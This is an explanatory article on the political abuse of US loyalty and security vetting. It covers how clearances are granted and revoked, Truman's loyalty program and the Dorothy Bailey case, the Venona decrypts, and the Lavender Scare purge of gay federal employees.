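# Political abuse of loyalty and security vetting, from the Lavender Scare to clearance revocations and the control of AI

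## How security vetting works and what counts as abusing it

Personnel vetting means investigating a person and deciding whether to trust them with a job, a place or information. Every government that keeps secrets does some of it. In the United States the best-known outcome is a security clearance, a formal finding that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level, such as Secret or Top Secret. There is a good case for screening, since one employee with access can give away what thousands of colleagues have protected. But it also gives the officials who run it an easy way to get rid of people. Since the 1940s American officials have used vetting against suspected communists, gay men and women, critics of a sitting president, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the atomic bomb. Similar questions now arise about vetting the people who build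 the most powerful AI systems.

### Loyalty, suitability and security

Officials who vet people usually assess three things at once. Loyalty concerns whether a person would act against the country or for another one. Suitability concerns whether the person is honest, sober and law-abiding enough for government work. Security concerns how likely secrets are to get out through the person, for any reason. Someone can easily pass on one and fail on another. An official who loves his country but talks too much when drunk is loyal and still a security risk, as is a loyal engineer whose parents live under a government that could threaten them. A clerk who pads her expenses may be unfit for federal employment even if she never sees a secret and nobody doubts her allegiance.

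American law has a separate procedure for deciding whether someone is suitable for federal employment. Under the federal regulations, officials judge whether a person's character or conduct could harm "the integrity or efficiency of the service" (eCFR, *Suitability and Fitness*). They may consider only ten factors, including crime, dishonesty, unpaid taxes, violence and illegal drug use. Only one factor concerns loyalty, and it covers acts meant to overthrow the government by force, not opinions. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, oversees the system. For decades, OPM could rule out unsuitable applicants, while agencies handled misconduct by established staff, who could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate body (Government Executive, 2026). Since July 30, 2026, OPM has been able to order the removal of an established employee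 for conduct after hiring, if the employing agency refers the case. Under another rule, issued in August, OPM also hears the employee's appeal (OPM, 2026).

OPM's *Implementation Guide* (2026) says agencies must handle clearance matters separately from decisions about whether an employee is fit for the service, although a single incident can raise both kinds of concern. An arrest for fraud, for example, may show that an employee is unfit for the service and also that he needs money badly enough to sell classified information.

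Clearance rules assess loyalty and security together. Executive Order 12968, *Access to Classified Information*, which President Bill Clinton signed in August 1995, still governs clearances. One sentence of the order requires that a person's history affirmatively indicate loyalty to the United States, as well as strength of character, honesty, reliability, discretion, sound judgment and freedom from "potential for coercion". The U.S. Army's *Adjudicative Guidelines* page likewise describes a single inquiry into "loyalty, character, trustworthiness, and reliability". An official who suspects disloyalty but cannot prove it can therefore allege unreliability, a milder charge that needs less evidence.

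Loyalty is also the hardest of these things to establish. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets clearance policy, and its current criteria, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), state, "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." An investigator can find a hidden bank account but not a fact that proves someone loyal, so an agency that insists on proof ends up looking at beliefs and friends. The allegiance in question is to the United States, not to whoever currently runs it.

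### One clearance from start to finish

An engineer whom an intelligence agency wants to hire cannot apply for a security clearance on her own. An agency has to sponsor her, normally with a conditional job offer. Unless it clears its whole staff, the agency may sponsor her only if the work creates a foreseeable need for access to classified information. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* require the agency to rate the post for risk and sensitivity first, and that rating determines how deep the investigation goes.

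She then fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86. Investigators check her credit and background, and some agencies also require a polygraph and a psychological or medical examination. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* page says the process takes nine to twelve months on average. She must also consent in writing to let investigators obtain her bank records, credit reports and foreign travel records for as long as she has access and for three years afterwards.

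The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts most investigations. It is part of the Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, DCSA investigations took 82 days in the tier that includes Top Secret and 57 in the tier that includes Secret. Such official figures deserve some caution, because *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analyzed were inaccurate and that much of what Congress and the public received for 2020 to 2024 understated the delays. The Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that roughly 80 percent of people in all kinds of federal vetting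 start work on a preliminary decision, before their vetting is complete, though only about half of agencies had supplied data.

Next comes adjudication, the step at which an official weighs the investigator's file against written criteria and decides. Those criteria are the 2017 guidelines, which practitioners know as SEAD 4, short for Security Executive Agent Directive 4. There are thirteen:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference;
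- sexual behavior, personal conduct and criminal conduct;
- financial considerations;
- alcohol consumption, drug involvement and psychological conditions;
- handling of protected information, use of information technology and outside activities.

Each guideline describes a concern, then lists conditions that may disqualify a person and conditions that may mitigate the concern. For example, a foreign relative counts against the engineer if the tie creates a heightened risk of pressure, but matters little if she is unlikely ever to have to choose between that relative's interests and her country's.

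Under the approach ODNI calls the whole-person concept, the adjudicator considers all reliable information about an applicant, favorable and unfavorable. He weighs it in light of nine factors, including the seriousness of the conduct, how recent it was, her age at the time, her motive and the chance of a repeat. The result must be "an overall common sense judgment", not a points total. One bad fact under one guideline can be enough to refuse her. He can also approve her with a warning, or with an exception if the agency can manage the specific risk.

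Two rules tilt this judgment against the applicant. The U.S. Code's *Procedures* (1996), which Congress enacted in 1994, requires that access be "clearly consistent with the national security interests of the United States". The engineer's file therefore has to support trusting her, and a lack of evidence against her is not enough. The executive order adds that "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security", which in practice means against the applicant, whereas a criminal court acquits when in doubt. The difference is defensible because a leak is often impossible to undo, while a wrongful refusal loses the government one employee. But it also means that an official who wants to refuse somebody needs only a doubt, and most people have given grounds for one by the age of forty. The statute's standard applies "except as may be permitted by the President", so a president can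 also grant access to someone who has not passed.

If the engineer succeeds, the checking continues. Agencies used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years, but DCSA stopped offering those reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Continuous vetting has replaced them. Computers search public and government records, and an alert, such as one for an arrest, prompts further inquiry. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that the agency has started to use AI for what one official called "little tiny decisions" that then go up to a human. Alerts that needed investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. When something adverse turns up, the adjudicator considers whether the engineer reported it herself and told the truth about it, and whether to suspend her clearance in the meantime.

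Suppose the answer is no. Executive Order 12968 entitles her, on paper, to a good deal:

1. a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits;
2. on request, the documents behind the decision, and a lawyer at her own expense;
3. a chance to reply in writing and ask for a review, and to appear in person at some point;
4. an appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

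The same order lets agencies avoid these steps in several ways. An agency head can skip a particular step by certifying that it would reveal classified information, or bypass the whole procedure by determining that it is incompatible with national security. Both decisions are conclusive. The least conspicuous way is to find that she no longer needs access, which requires no judgment about whether she can be trusted. That finding is discretionary and cannot be appealed. The order creates no enforceable rights, and courts have mostly declined to review the merits of a refusal.

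### Who holds clearances, and what losing one costs

About 5.5 million people were eligible for access to classified information in early fiscal 2026, but only 2.2 to 2.4 million were in posts that gave them access, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site that drew on Department of War data. These figures are not exact national totals, because the department's count omits four of its own intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, and includes people who have left but remain eligible. The last government-wide figure that GAO cites is about 5.4 million, for October 2022, which includes people in sensitive positions who may never see classified information.

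Many of these people need a clearance to be employable. Some agencies make eligibility a condition of employment, so an employee who loses it loses her job, however good her work is. A contractor's employee cannot stay on a classified project without it. Finding another job in the same field is also hard, because SEAD 4 requires agencies to record their decisions in shared databases, except where secrecy prevents it, and the next employer's security office will normally see the revocation. She cannot reapply without a sponsor, and a sponsor has little reason to choose her over a candidate who is ready to start. Waiting for clearances can delay hiring. In September 2026, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires held up for clearances, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

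Someone who left government in good standing within the past two years can usually regain access without a new investigation, if the old one is less than five years old. That makes eligibility a "career asset", in the words of ClearanceJobs, so revocation can hurt even a retired official who no longer sees classified information.

### Four signs of political abuse

Political abuse of vetting means using screening to punish or exclude people for their group membership, opinions or opposition rather than for the risk they pose. Officials rarely admit to it, so outsiders have to infer it. Four signs help, though some are stronger evidence than others.

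The most basic abuse of vetting is to use a criterion with no nexus to risk, meaning no demonstrated link between a fact about a person and the risk they pose in the job. Heavy debt has a nexus because people in debt can be bribed. Under Executive Order 10450 of 1953, agencies argued that gay employees were open to blackmail, but nobody had demonstrated that link, so it was not enough to establish a nexus. The current executive order forbids any inference from sexual orientation alone or from mental health counseling alone.

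Choosing targets by group or opinion may also be a sign of abuse. The government promises not to discriminate in clearances by race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability or sexual orientation, but that list omits political opinion and party. Some opinions do bear on risk, and the allegiance guideline covers sympathy with groups that use violence or other illegal means against the government. An uneven outcome doesn't prove abuse either, since any honest rule about foreign relatives will affect immigrants most. Comparing how an agency treated people with the same record but different politics gives better evidence.

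Summary revocation withdraws a clearance without the notice, reasons and appeal that other holders receive. It can be legitimate, for instance when disclosing the reasons would expose an informant, but that justification is weak if the official who revoked the clearance has already explained his reasons on television.

A punitive purpose is the sign closest to abuse itself and the hardest to prove. Clearance decisions are supposed to predict future conduct, so an official who presents a revocation as punishment for something the person said has revealed that purpose. Without such a statement, the timing and effect of the revocation can suggest a motive. For example, revoking access that someone no longer uses protects very little, so security is less likely to be the reason.

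An invented case shows how these signs can conflict. Nora, an analyst at an intelligence agency, tells a congressional committee in March that the agency exaggerated a program's results. In April a check finds that she has an unreported lodger, a foreign graduate student. SEAD 4 lists both an unreported foreign contact and a shared home that creates a risk as possible grounds for disqualification. The agency gives Nora written reasons and the documents, hears her in person and revokes her clearance, and the appeal panel agrees. The criterion is connected to risk, and the agency followed every step. But two colleagues with unreported lodgers received only warnings the year before. Perhaps the director wanted Nora gone and used the lodger as a pretext. Or perhaps the student's father works for a foreign intelligence service, and the agency cannot tell her so. The written reasons could be the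 same in either case, because the adjudicator needed only a doubt to revoke her clearance. The order lets Nora request her own file, but to tell the two explanations apart she would also need to see her colleagues' files and know who ordered the check and when.

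## The federal loyalty programs, 1939 to 1953

In 1939, Congress added a loyalty test for federal employees to the Hatch Act, a statute meant to keep civil servants out of party politics. The new section barred them from belonging to any organization that advocated overthrowing the constitutional form of government. *The Federal Loyalty Program* (Rackow, 1961) traces much of the pressure to Martin Dies, who chaired the House Committee on Un-American Activities. Dies had no membership lists for the Communist Party, so he tended to treat everyone in a group that contained one communist as a sympathizer. He gave the Attorney General the names of 1,121 employees he called disloyal, and agencies dismissed two of them.

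In February 1943 Dies denounced thirty-nine more people on the House floor and asked his colleagues to stop their pay through the budget for the Treasury and the Post Office, where he said they all worked. Only William Pickens did. He was also the only Black person on the list, and the House voted to stop his pay alone. After another member called that "almost lynch law", the House set up a subcommittee to examine the charges, and Congress eventually cut off the salaries of three other men. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946) the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional because a permanent bar from federal employment was a punishment, and Congress could not punish named people without a trial.

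### How Truman's program worked

President Harry Truman wanted a uniform program that would keep out Soviet agents and also restore public confidence in the civil service. On March 21, 1947, he signed the first one to cover all civilian employees. The full text, in the Truman Library's *Executive Order 9835*, opens with a promise of "maximum protection" against disloyal infiltrators and equal protection for loyal employees against unfounded accusations. Each case could go through four stages:

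1. A name check. Agencies sent the FBI the names of everyone on their staff, and the FBI looked for them in its records. For applicants, investigators also consulted military intelligence, police and Un-American Activities Committee files, and contacted schools and former employers.
2. A full field investigation, if the check turned up anything derogatory. Agents went out and questioned people who knew the employee.
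3. A hearing before a loyalty board of at least three officials from the employee's own agency. The employee could bring a lawyer and witnesses. The written charges had to be only as specific as the agency thought "security considerations permit".
4. An appeal to the head of the agency, and then to a Loyalty Review Board in the Civil Service Commission, which could only advise.

There were eventually about 150 agency boards. An employee who lost before one could still win on appeal. In 1950 a Post Office employee lost before his department's board and then before the Postmaster General, but the Review Board found no reasonable grounds for believing he was disloyal and recommended that he get his job back, according to *Jason v. Summerfield, Postmaster General* (1954).

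The order listed six kinds of conduct that a board could consider, including espionage, treason, leaking, and membership in, or "sympathetic association" with, any organization that the Attorney General had designated totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. The Attorney General compiled this list without notifying the organizations or hearing their side. In 1951 the Supreme Court allowed listed organizations to sue, but Rackow points out that an employee still could not contest the listing or prove that his own membership had been innocent. Membership was officially not conclusive, but in practice an employee might have to answer for what other members had said.

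The order also let investigators withhold the names of confidential informants if they told the agency enough about them to judge the informants' statements.

### Dorothy Bailey's two hearings

Dorothy Bailey trained staff at the United States Employment Service, a job that gave her no access to secrets. She had worked for the government from 1939 until a staff cut in 1947, and returned in the spring of 1948. That July a regional loyalty board sent her a list of questions, which the D.C. Circuit's *Bailey v. Richardson* (1950) reproduces in part. The board said it had information that she was or had been a member of the Communist Party, had attended its meetings and associated with known members, and had belonged to two organizations on the Attorney General's list. It gave no dates or places and did not name its sources.

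Bailey admitted that she had briefly belonged to one of the two, the American League for Peace and Democracy, and denied everything else under oath. She did recall going to one communist meeting in 1932, for a college seminar on the platforms of the various parties. At the hearing, her pastor and three Employment Service officials spoke for her, and nobody testified against her. The board found reasonable grounds to believe her disloyal, told her agency to dismiss her, and barred her from civil service examinations for three years.

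She appealed to the Loyalty Review Board with affidavits from about seventy people. Some of her evidence would have been hard for a Communist Party member to produce. In 1940, while Stalin had a pact with Hitler, she had supported American aid to the countries fighting Germany. She favored the Marshall Plan, which the party opposed, and she had urged her union's officers to sign statements that they were not communists.

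The evidence against Bailey consisted of FBI reports of unsworn statements. One informant had concluded from the company she kept that she was a party member. Another believed that she was a member or, if not, that the party's leaders in Washington entirely controlled her. It is hard to see how she could have rebutted this, since proof that she had never joined would not have disproved the claim that they controlled her.

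Her lawyers asked whether any of the informants had been active in her union, which had factional quarrels. Seth Richardson, the Review Board's chairman, replied, "I haven't the slightest knowledge as to who they were". The FBI had withheld their identities from the board and certified only that at least five of the reports came from experienced and reliable informants, so nobody who decided the case could check whether an accuser had a grudge. The board upheld the finding in February 1949.

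Bailey sued, and in March 1950 the court of appeals upheld her dismissal by two votes to one. Judge E. Barrett Prettyman conceded that she had not had a trial but concluded that she was not entitled to one. He reasoned that a government job was neither property nor liberty, so due process did not protect it, and the President could remove anyone whose loyalty he doubted. Prettyman also thought it would be wrong to make the President choose, during a contest with the Soviet Union, between keeping a suspect and exposing the people who had informed on her. He wrote that, as far as the Constitution was concerned, "the President can discriminate for political reasons", and that any protection employees had against this came from statutes and regulations. He struck down only the three-year bar, because it was a punishment under *Lovett*.

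Judge Henry Edgerton, dissenting, thought the whole proceeding was a punishment, because the public would hardly distinguish a finding of disloyalty from one of treason. He also explained that the missing details mattered because Bailey could not offer an alibi or show mistaken identity without knowing when or where she was supposed to have done anything.

The Supreme Court divided four to four in 1951, which left the ruling in place. The ninth justice, Tom Clark, took no part. He had been Attorney General when the program began and had been responsible for the list. Other employees dismissed under the program won their cases at the Court later in the 1950s, but only because officials had broken their own rules. *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) was the first case the Court decided on the ground that a worker had been unable to question his accusers.

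### From reasonable grounds to reasonable doubt

Bailey lost under the more lenient of the program's two standards. Until 1951, a board could recommend removal only if the evidence as a whole gave it "reasonable grounds" for believing the employee disloyal. On April 28, 1951, during the Korean War and as conservatives in Congress called for a stricter program, Truman signed *Executive Order 10241* (Truman Library), which amended the standard so that a board needed to find only "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved".

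The two standards differ most when the evidence is thin. Suppose a file contains one plausible accusation from an unnamed source and one plausible denial, and the board cannot tell which is true. Under the first standard, the board keeps the employee because it has no good reason to believe he is disloyal, but under the second it dismisses him because its uncertainty is itself a doubt. The government no longer had to give grounds for believing the accusation, and the employee had to dispel it, often without knowing where it came from. The present rule that adjudicators resolve any doubt in favor of national security works in much the same way, but it governs access to secrets, while Truman's standard applied to every civilian job.

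The Review Board also reopened cases that employees had already won. In *Peters v. Hobby* (1955), the Supreme Court held that the board had no authority to do this on its own initiative.

### How many people, and how many spies

Time's *Some Were Disloyal* reported an early tally by Attorney General Clark. The loyalty check found nothing against 2,110,521 employees, but another 6,344, about 0.3 percent, needed further investigation by the FBI. Of these, 883 resigned before a hearing, and 44 merely shared a name with a suspect. Boards decided 1,092 cases and judged 59 people disloyal. By the end of April 1951 the government had dismissed 308 people, and 3,103 had resigned while under investigation, according to The Press' *Loyalty Boards in U.S* (1951). The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* reports that more than five million people were screened from 1947 to 1956, with an estimated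 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations. That period includes the first years of President Dwight Eisenhower's stricter program.

Resignations outnumbered dismissals by ten to one in the 1951 count. They are hard to interpret because both a Soviet agent who learned of an investigation and a loyal stenographer who could not afford a lawyer would have had good reason to leave quietly.

Most of the people under suspicion kept their jobs. *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* (Jahoda and Cook, 1952) cites an official statement that full field investigations cleared about sixty employees for every one they did not clear. This ratio is some evidence that the boards were careful, but a calculation with invented error rates shows that it is also what one should expect when a government searches a very large group for something very rare.

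In a hypothetical workforce of two million, 200 employees are spies, which is probably a high estimate for 1947. The screening flags 90 percent of the spies and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else, making it more accurate than any real loyalty test is likely to be.

| | Spies | Loyal employees |
|---|---|---|
| In the workforce (assumed) | 200 | 1,999,800 |
| Flagged | 180 | 19,998 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 1,979,802 |

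This test flags 111 loyal people for every spy it catches, so someone it flags has less than a 1 percent chance of being a spy. If it wrongly flagged only one loyal person in a thousand, it would still flag eleven loyal people for every spy it caught. In the actual program, even if 200 spies had been at work and all of them were among Clark's 6,344, about 97 percent of that group would have been innocent of spying.

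The program's hearings could have corrected the first test's mistakes, but only by relying on new evidence. If a hearing had the same error rates as the first test and made its mistakes independently, it would find against 162 of the flagged spies and only 200 of the flagged loyal employees. Bailey's boards heard new evidence in her favor but then relied on the same FBI reports that had put her under suspicion. Those reports came from informants the boards could not question, so an informant's error would carry through both stages.

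If the boards were looking for disloyalty, which was surely more common than espionage, the ratio would be better, but the program's purpose would be unclear. Jahoda and Cook could find no official statement of that purpose. Nearly all the experts they consulted agreed on keeping out potential spies, but they agreed on little else.

### What the decrypted cables showed

The loyalty program was aimed at a real threat, since a good number of Soviet spies had worked in the government. In February 1943 the U.S. Army began work on encrypted Soviet messages it had been collecting since 1939, in a project later code-named Venona. According to NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), the analysts set out to read diplomatic traffic and discovered that some of it concerned espionage. One of the first readable cables, sent by KGB officers in New York in 1944, showed that Soviet intelligence had penetrated the atomic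 bomb project. Haynes and Klehr's *Venona* (2017) reports that by 1948 the decrypts had revealed Soviet recruits in virtually every American agency of military or diplomatic importance, and it puts the number of Americans involved in the hundreds. They included Duncan Lee, an assistant to the head of the wartime intelligence service. The evidence also points to Alger Hiss at the State Department and Harry Dexter White, a senior Treasury official.

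But the loyalty boards do not appear to have found these people. *Secrecy* (1997), a history published by a federal commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, traces their discovery to defectors, codebreakers and the FBI. Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for Soviet intelligence, went to the FBI in November 1945, sixteen months before Truman's order. Her information revived interest in Whittaker Chambers, another former agent. From 1947 the FBI matched cover names in the Venona cables to real people. The cables exposed Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, whose confession led through two accomplices to Julius Rosenberg. Judith Coplon was still a Justice Department official when the FBI arrested her in March 1949, two years after the name checks began. William Weisband, who told the Soviets that the Americans were reading their cables, worked for the Army's codebreaking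 agency.

Counterintelligence officers started from a specific trace, such as a cover name or a courier's memory of a meeting, and looked for the person who fitted it. This avoided most of the base-rate problem, because they were not testing two million people for a trait. Old memberships were also an unpromising lead for a board to start from. The FBI had been infiltrating the Communist Party since 1936, and by the late 1940s the party was of little use to Moscow as a source of recruits. *Secrecy* describes the KGB of that period as reduced to "recruiting thieves as spies". If so, there were fewer spies left to catch by the time Truman lowered the standard of proof in 1951.

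In the program's favor, it may have deterred some agents, who resigned or never applied and so would not appear in any count of dismissals. Venona also shows that Prettyman's dilemma was sometimes real. By 1950 the Army and the FBI had identified Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos when he was nineteen, as a Soviet source. Nobody prosecuted him, apparently because a trial would have revealed the decrypts. A government in that position needs some way to remove a person without showing its evidence. But the officials who guarded Venona kept it from the CIA until 1952 and, it seems, from Truman. Ordinary loyalty boards are therefore unlikely to have had it, and the evidence that Bailey's board withheld from her was hearsay about her friends.

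*Secrecy* also judges the government's response restrained compared with the raids and deportations after the First World War and the internment camps of the Second. That is fair with respect to raids and camps, but much of the harm in the loyalty years was harder to count.

### Silence and the China specialists

In the autumn of 1951, Jahoda and Cook's team interviewed seventy professional federal employees in Washington at length. Most thought some kind of security program was necessary, and they also described how they had changed their own behavior. One man burned old copies of the *New Masses*, a communist magazine, that he had found while moving house. Several people thought it safer to buy the liberal weekly *The Nation* at a newsstand than to be on its subscriber list. Another took an earlier bus to work because the regular passengers on his usual one discussed politics. Two of those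 approached refused to take part, one of them because "I don't know whether the Government approves of this study."

The program also affected hiring. A senior official said that those who made appointments in his department would not risk hiring anyone who might be "anything but a conservative". They never had to give a reason, and told the applicant that the job had gone to someone else. The program's totals do not include these applicants.

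Jahoda and Cook called the study exploratory. The interviewers found people through personal introductions, so the sample was not representative and cannot show how common any of this was. People frightened enough to keep quiet may also have been the least likely to talk to a stranger for several hours. The interviews also cannot separate the effects of Truman's program from those of the congressional hearings or of Senator Joseph McCarthy, whose accusations of communism in government had made him famous the year before. The employees did not separate them either. One who considered the federal investigations necessary said that, given them, "McCarthy is psychologically inevitable".

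China was a particularly dangerous subject. After the communists won the civil war there in 1949, Republicans blamed disloyal officials in the State Department for "losing" the country. One interviewee remembered that a year or two before the interview, people in his office had argued every point of view on whether to admit the new government to the United Nations. If a colleague argued for admission now, he said, "I would not believe my ears."

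John Service was one of the diplomats whom the Republicans had in mind. Reporting from China during the war, he had described the communists as stronger and better organized than the Nationalist government that Washington supported. In 1945 the FBI arrested him for passing copies of his reports to the editor of *Amerasia*, a left-leaning magazine, but a grand jury declined to indict him. Leaking is an obvious security concern, and the State Department could reasonably have disciplined him for it. The department investigated and cleared him in 1945, 1946, 1947 and 1949. Then the Loyalty Review Board reopened the case, applied the new standard and found a reasonable doubt. Secretary of State Dean Acheson dismissed him in December 1951. In his brief to the court of appeals, *John S. Service v. John Foster Dulles* (1956), Service argued that Acheson had acted "solely" on the Board's finding and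 had made no judgment of his own. The Supreme Court ruled for Service in 1957, more than five years after his dismissal, because the department had broken its own regulations.

John Paton Davies, who had sent similar reports from wartime China, kept his job longer. Several inquiries cleared him too. But in April 1953 Eisenhower replaced Truman's order with Executive Order 10450, which let an agency dismiss an employee without questioning his loyalty, by finding that keeping him was not "clearly consistent with the interests of national security". Agencies were already dismissing gay employees as security risks without alleging disloyalty. In November 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles dismissed Davies under the new order, saying that he lacked judgment, discretion and reliability, but not calling him disloyal.

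## The exclusion of gay and lesbian employees, 1950 to 1995

The State Department had been removing gay employees for years before it dismissed Davies. In 1946 the Senate Appropriations Committee, worried about security, attached a rider to the department's budget that let the Secretary of State dismiss employees to protect national security. The department tightened its checks and began looking for gay staff, but few outsiders noticed. On February 9, 1950, McCarthy claimed to have a list of 205 communists who worked at the department. Eleven days later he described individual cases to the Senate. Two of them concerned gay men, and McCarthy said an intelligence official had told him that practically every active communist was "twisted mentally or physically in some way".

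In late February 1950 John Peurifoy, who ran the State Department's administration, told a Senate subcommittee that the department had already ousted 91 homosexuals as security risks. *These People Are Frightened to Death* (Adkins, 2016) describes a press frenzy and a public outcry after his testimony. Thousands of people lost their jobs in the purge that followed, which historians call the Lavender Scare. The main security argument for it was that gay employees were easy to blackmail.

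### Two Senate inquiries

Senators Kenneth Wherry, a Republican, and Lister Hill, a Democrat, held the first inquiry between March and May 1950. Their best-known witness, Roy Blick, the head of the Washington police vice squad, said that 5,000 homosexuals lived in the city and about 3,700 of them worked for the government. Blick was largely guessing. Police records for the previous three years listed 457 people who had said on arrest that they worked for the government, including some who did not work for it.

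Wherry wanted to know whether any of the 91 had returned to government jobs. The Civil Service Commission, which oversaw federal employment, found thirteen who had and began removing them. Blick also claimed that between 90 and 100 people had resigned since the inquiry began. Wherry reasoned that a larger investigation would drive out more, and in June the Senate ordered one.

The investigation went to a subcommittee under Senator Clyde Hoey of North Carolina. Truman had closed personnel files to Congress, so the White House and the subcommittee had to negotiate. James Webb, a senior State Department official who later ran NASA, met Truman on June 22 to settle what the President called "a proper basis for cooperation", and met Hoey six days later, according to NASA's review of his role (2022). The Hoey committee then sent questionnaires to the armed forces and 53 civilian agencies and held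 five days of closed hearings. It heard from intelligence officers, policemen, judges and doctors, but from no gay men or lesbians.

The witnesses disagreed more than the committee admitted. Howard Colvin, the acting head of the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, wrote that a gay employee was not necessarily a bad security risk and that agencies should decide each case on its merits. George Raines, a Navy captain and professor of psychiatry, said he had known a thousand well-adjusted gay men and lesbians, and that psychiatrists had a distorted view because "only sick people go to a doctor". Francis Flanagan, the committee's chief counsel and a close friend of McCarthy's, wrote the final report and left out most of this evidence.

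The U.S. Senate's *Employment of Homosexuals and Other Sex Perverts in Government* (1950) gave two reasons for excluding gay people from every federal job. The committee considered them unsuitable, on the grounds that their conduct was criminal and immoral and would corrupt the young people around them, and it considered them security risks. Only the second reason concerned secrets, but Senator Karl Mundt connected the two by arguing that even a gay janitor was dangerous, because he might bring in a friend who ended up running a division.

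### How officials built a case

Most cases began with the police. In 1947 the U.S. Park Police started a campaign against gay men in Washington's parks. The usual charge was disorderly conduct. A man could forfeit $25 at the police station and go home without seeing a judge, and his employer seldom heard about it.

That changed in the spring of 1950. The FBI collected the Washington arrest records and gave them to the Civil Service Commission, which passed the names to the employing agencies and later checked what they had done. In May the FBI told police departments across the country to note on the fingerprint cards they sent in whether the person arrested had a federal job. As Adkins points out, a man could now answer an undercover officer's suggestive remark in California and lose his job 2,000 miles away. Flanagan also met the chief judge of Washington's municipal court, and within weeks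 the judges abolished the $25 forfeiture for such cases. Defendants now had to put up $300 in cash and come to court.

Caseloads rose immediately under the new arrangements. Civilian agencies had handled 192 cases in the 39 months before April 1950, and handled 382 in the next seven months. The FBI also gathered names during the 1950s by watching gay bars and infiltrating the first gay and lesbian organizations, according to OutHistory's *FBI and Homosexuality*. Some cases started with an anonymous letter, or with a clerk comparing two lists. One of the Hoey committee's investigators went to the General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called, to discuss ten cases. He then searched the committee's police file, found two more GAO employees, and sent in their names.

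An investigator then interviewed the employee. Rainbow History Project's *The Lavender Scare* records the standard opening, in which the investigator said the Commission had information that the employee was a homosexual and asked, "What comment would you care to make?" The investigator did not have to disclose the information, so the employee could not tell whether it was an arrest record, a colleague's gossip or little evidence at all.

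In an October 1956 order, the U.S. Navy gave its investigators unusually detailed instructions for this stage. Before approaching a suspect, they were to gather enough evidence for a trial, and to identify and question the known homosexuals he met or wrote to. The Navy expected that interrogating him at that point would "usually result in a confession". It forbade investigators to use one man's case as a "springboard" for investigating everyone he named, and told them to avoid anything that looked like "witch hunting". But they were also to keep the names of people whom a witness merely suspected, in case these became useful, and to report other accusations to the naval authorities, who could then request a new investigation. One confession could still lead to several more cases. The Navy also warned that some of the names were false, because sailors who wanted to leave had made up affairs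 and named numerous supposed partners.

Civilian investigators questioned friends, relatives and acquaintances about an employee's private life, and pressed those they interrogated to name others they knew to be gay, according to the National Park Service's *Executive Order 10450*. An employee could refuse to answer and insist on written charges, which civil service rules guaranteed to most staff, but few did. Fighting meant discussing one's sex life with a panel of officials, and resigning was quicker and more private. In 1955 two women at the Federal Housing Administration went before its security board, where their lawyer argued that "immoral" and "sexual perversion" were too vague a standard.

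For a while, people who resigned had also been able to work for the government again. The State Department let most of the 91 leave for "personal reasons" and kept the real reasons in a confidential file, and 23 of them got other federal jobs. The Hoey committee called this a glaring example of mishandling. By December 1950, 22 of the 23 had lost their new jobs too. Agencies now had to report the true reason for every resignation, so resigning quietly no longer protected anyone's chances of another government job.

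The committee's unpublished papers briefly describe some of the people involved. One man was supporting sick parents and had no other income. Another had married, fathered a child and tried to live as a heterosexual; an official remarked that "we would never have caught this fellow except this one time". A third killed himself by jumping off a bridge.

### The evidence for blackmail

The committee had good evidence that criminals blackmailed gay men. Police described gangs that found out about a respectable man's private life, sometimes posed as police officers, and took money from him for years. The committee inferred that spies could extort secrets in the same way. This was a reasonable hypothesis, and intelligence officers from the FBI, the CIA and the armed forces endorsed it, but they offered few examples.

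The only case that the committee described in any detail was that of Alfred Redl, a chief of Austrian counterintelligence some forty years earlier, whom the report calls "Captain Raedl". According to the committee, Russian agents discovered that he was gay, trapped him and threatened to expose him, and he gave them Austria's war plans. The committee said that his government found him out shortly after the First World War began. Redl killed himself in May 1913, more than a year before the war, and historians have since questioned whether the Russians blackmailed him, because they paid him well. Even if the story were accurate, it would show only that such blackmail was possible.

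The committee also mentioned, without details, that Nazi and communist agents had tried to threaten American employees with exposure, but it did not say that any had succeeded. An FBI official testified that Soviet intelligence wanted to know about the private lives and weaknesses of American officials. That interest would apply to gamblers and adulterers as much as to gay employees. NSA's *The Lavender Scare*, an official history, calls the Redl example "tenuous" and quotes the historian David Johnson, who found that the committee never identified a gay American who had been blackmailed into revealing state secrets.

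The government was also creating much of the blackmail risk itself. A blackmailer has power only if exposure would harm the victim more than giving in would. For a federal employee, exposure meant dismissal and, after 1950, a record that followed him to any other agency. Each measure the committee recommended to catch gay employees made exposure more harmful and so made the threat of it more effective.

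The policy also discouraged employees from reporting blackmail attempts, which was the response counterintelligence officers most wanted. Suppose a Soviet officer shows a gay American code clerk compromising photographs and asks for a document. If the clerk's agency does not dismiss gay employees, he can report the approach and lose only some privacy. If it does, reporting the approach ends his career, and his only chance of keeping his job is to cooperate. *Homosexuality and Personnel Security* (Sarbin, 1991) recounts a real case, as told by the head of the Defense Investigative Service. Foreign agents threatened to expose a woman as a lesbian unless she spied for them, but she refused and reported them, which revealed her secret.

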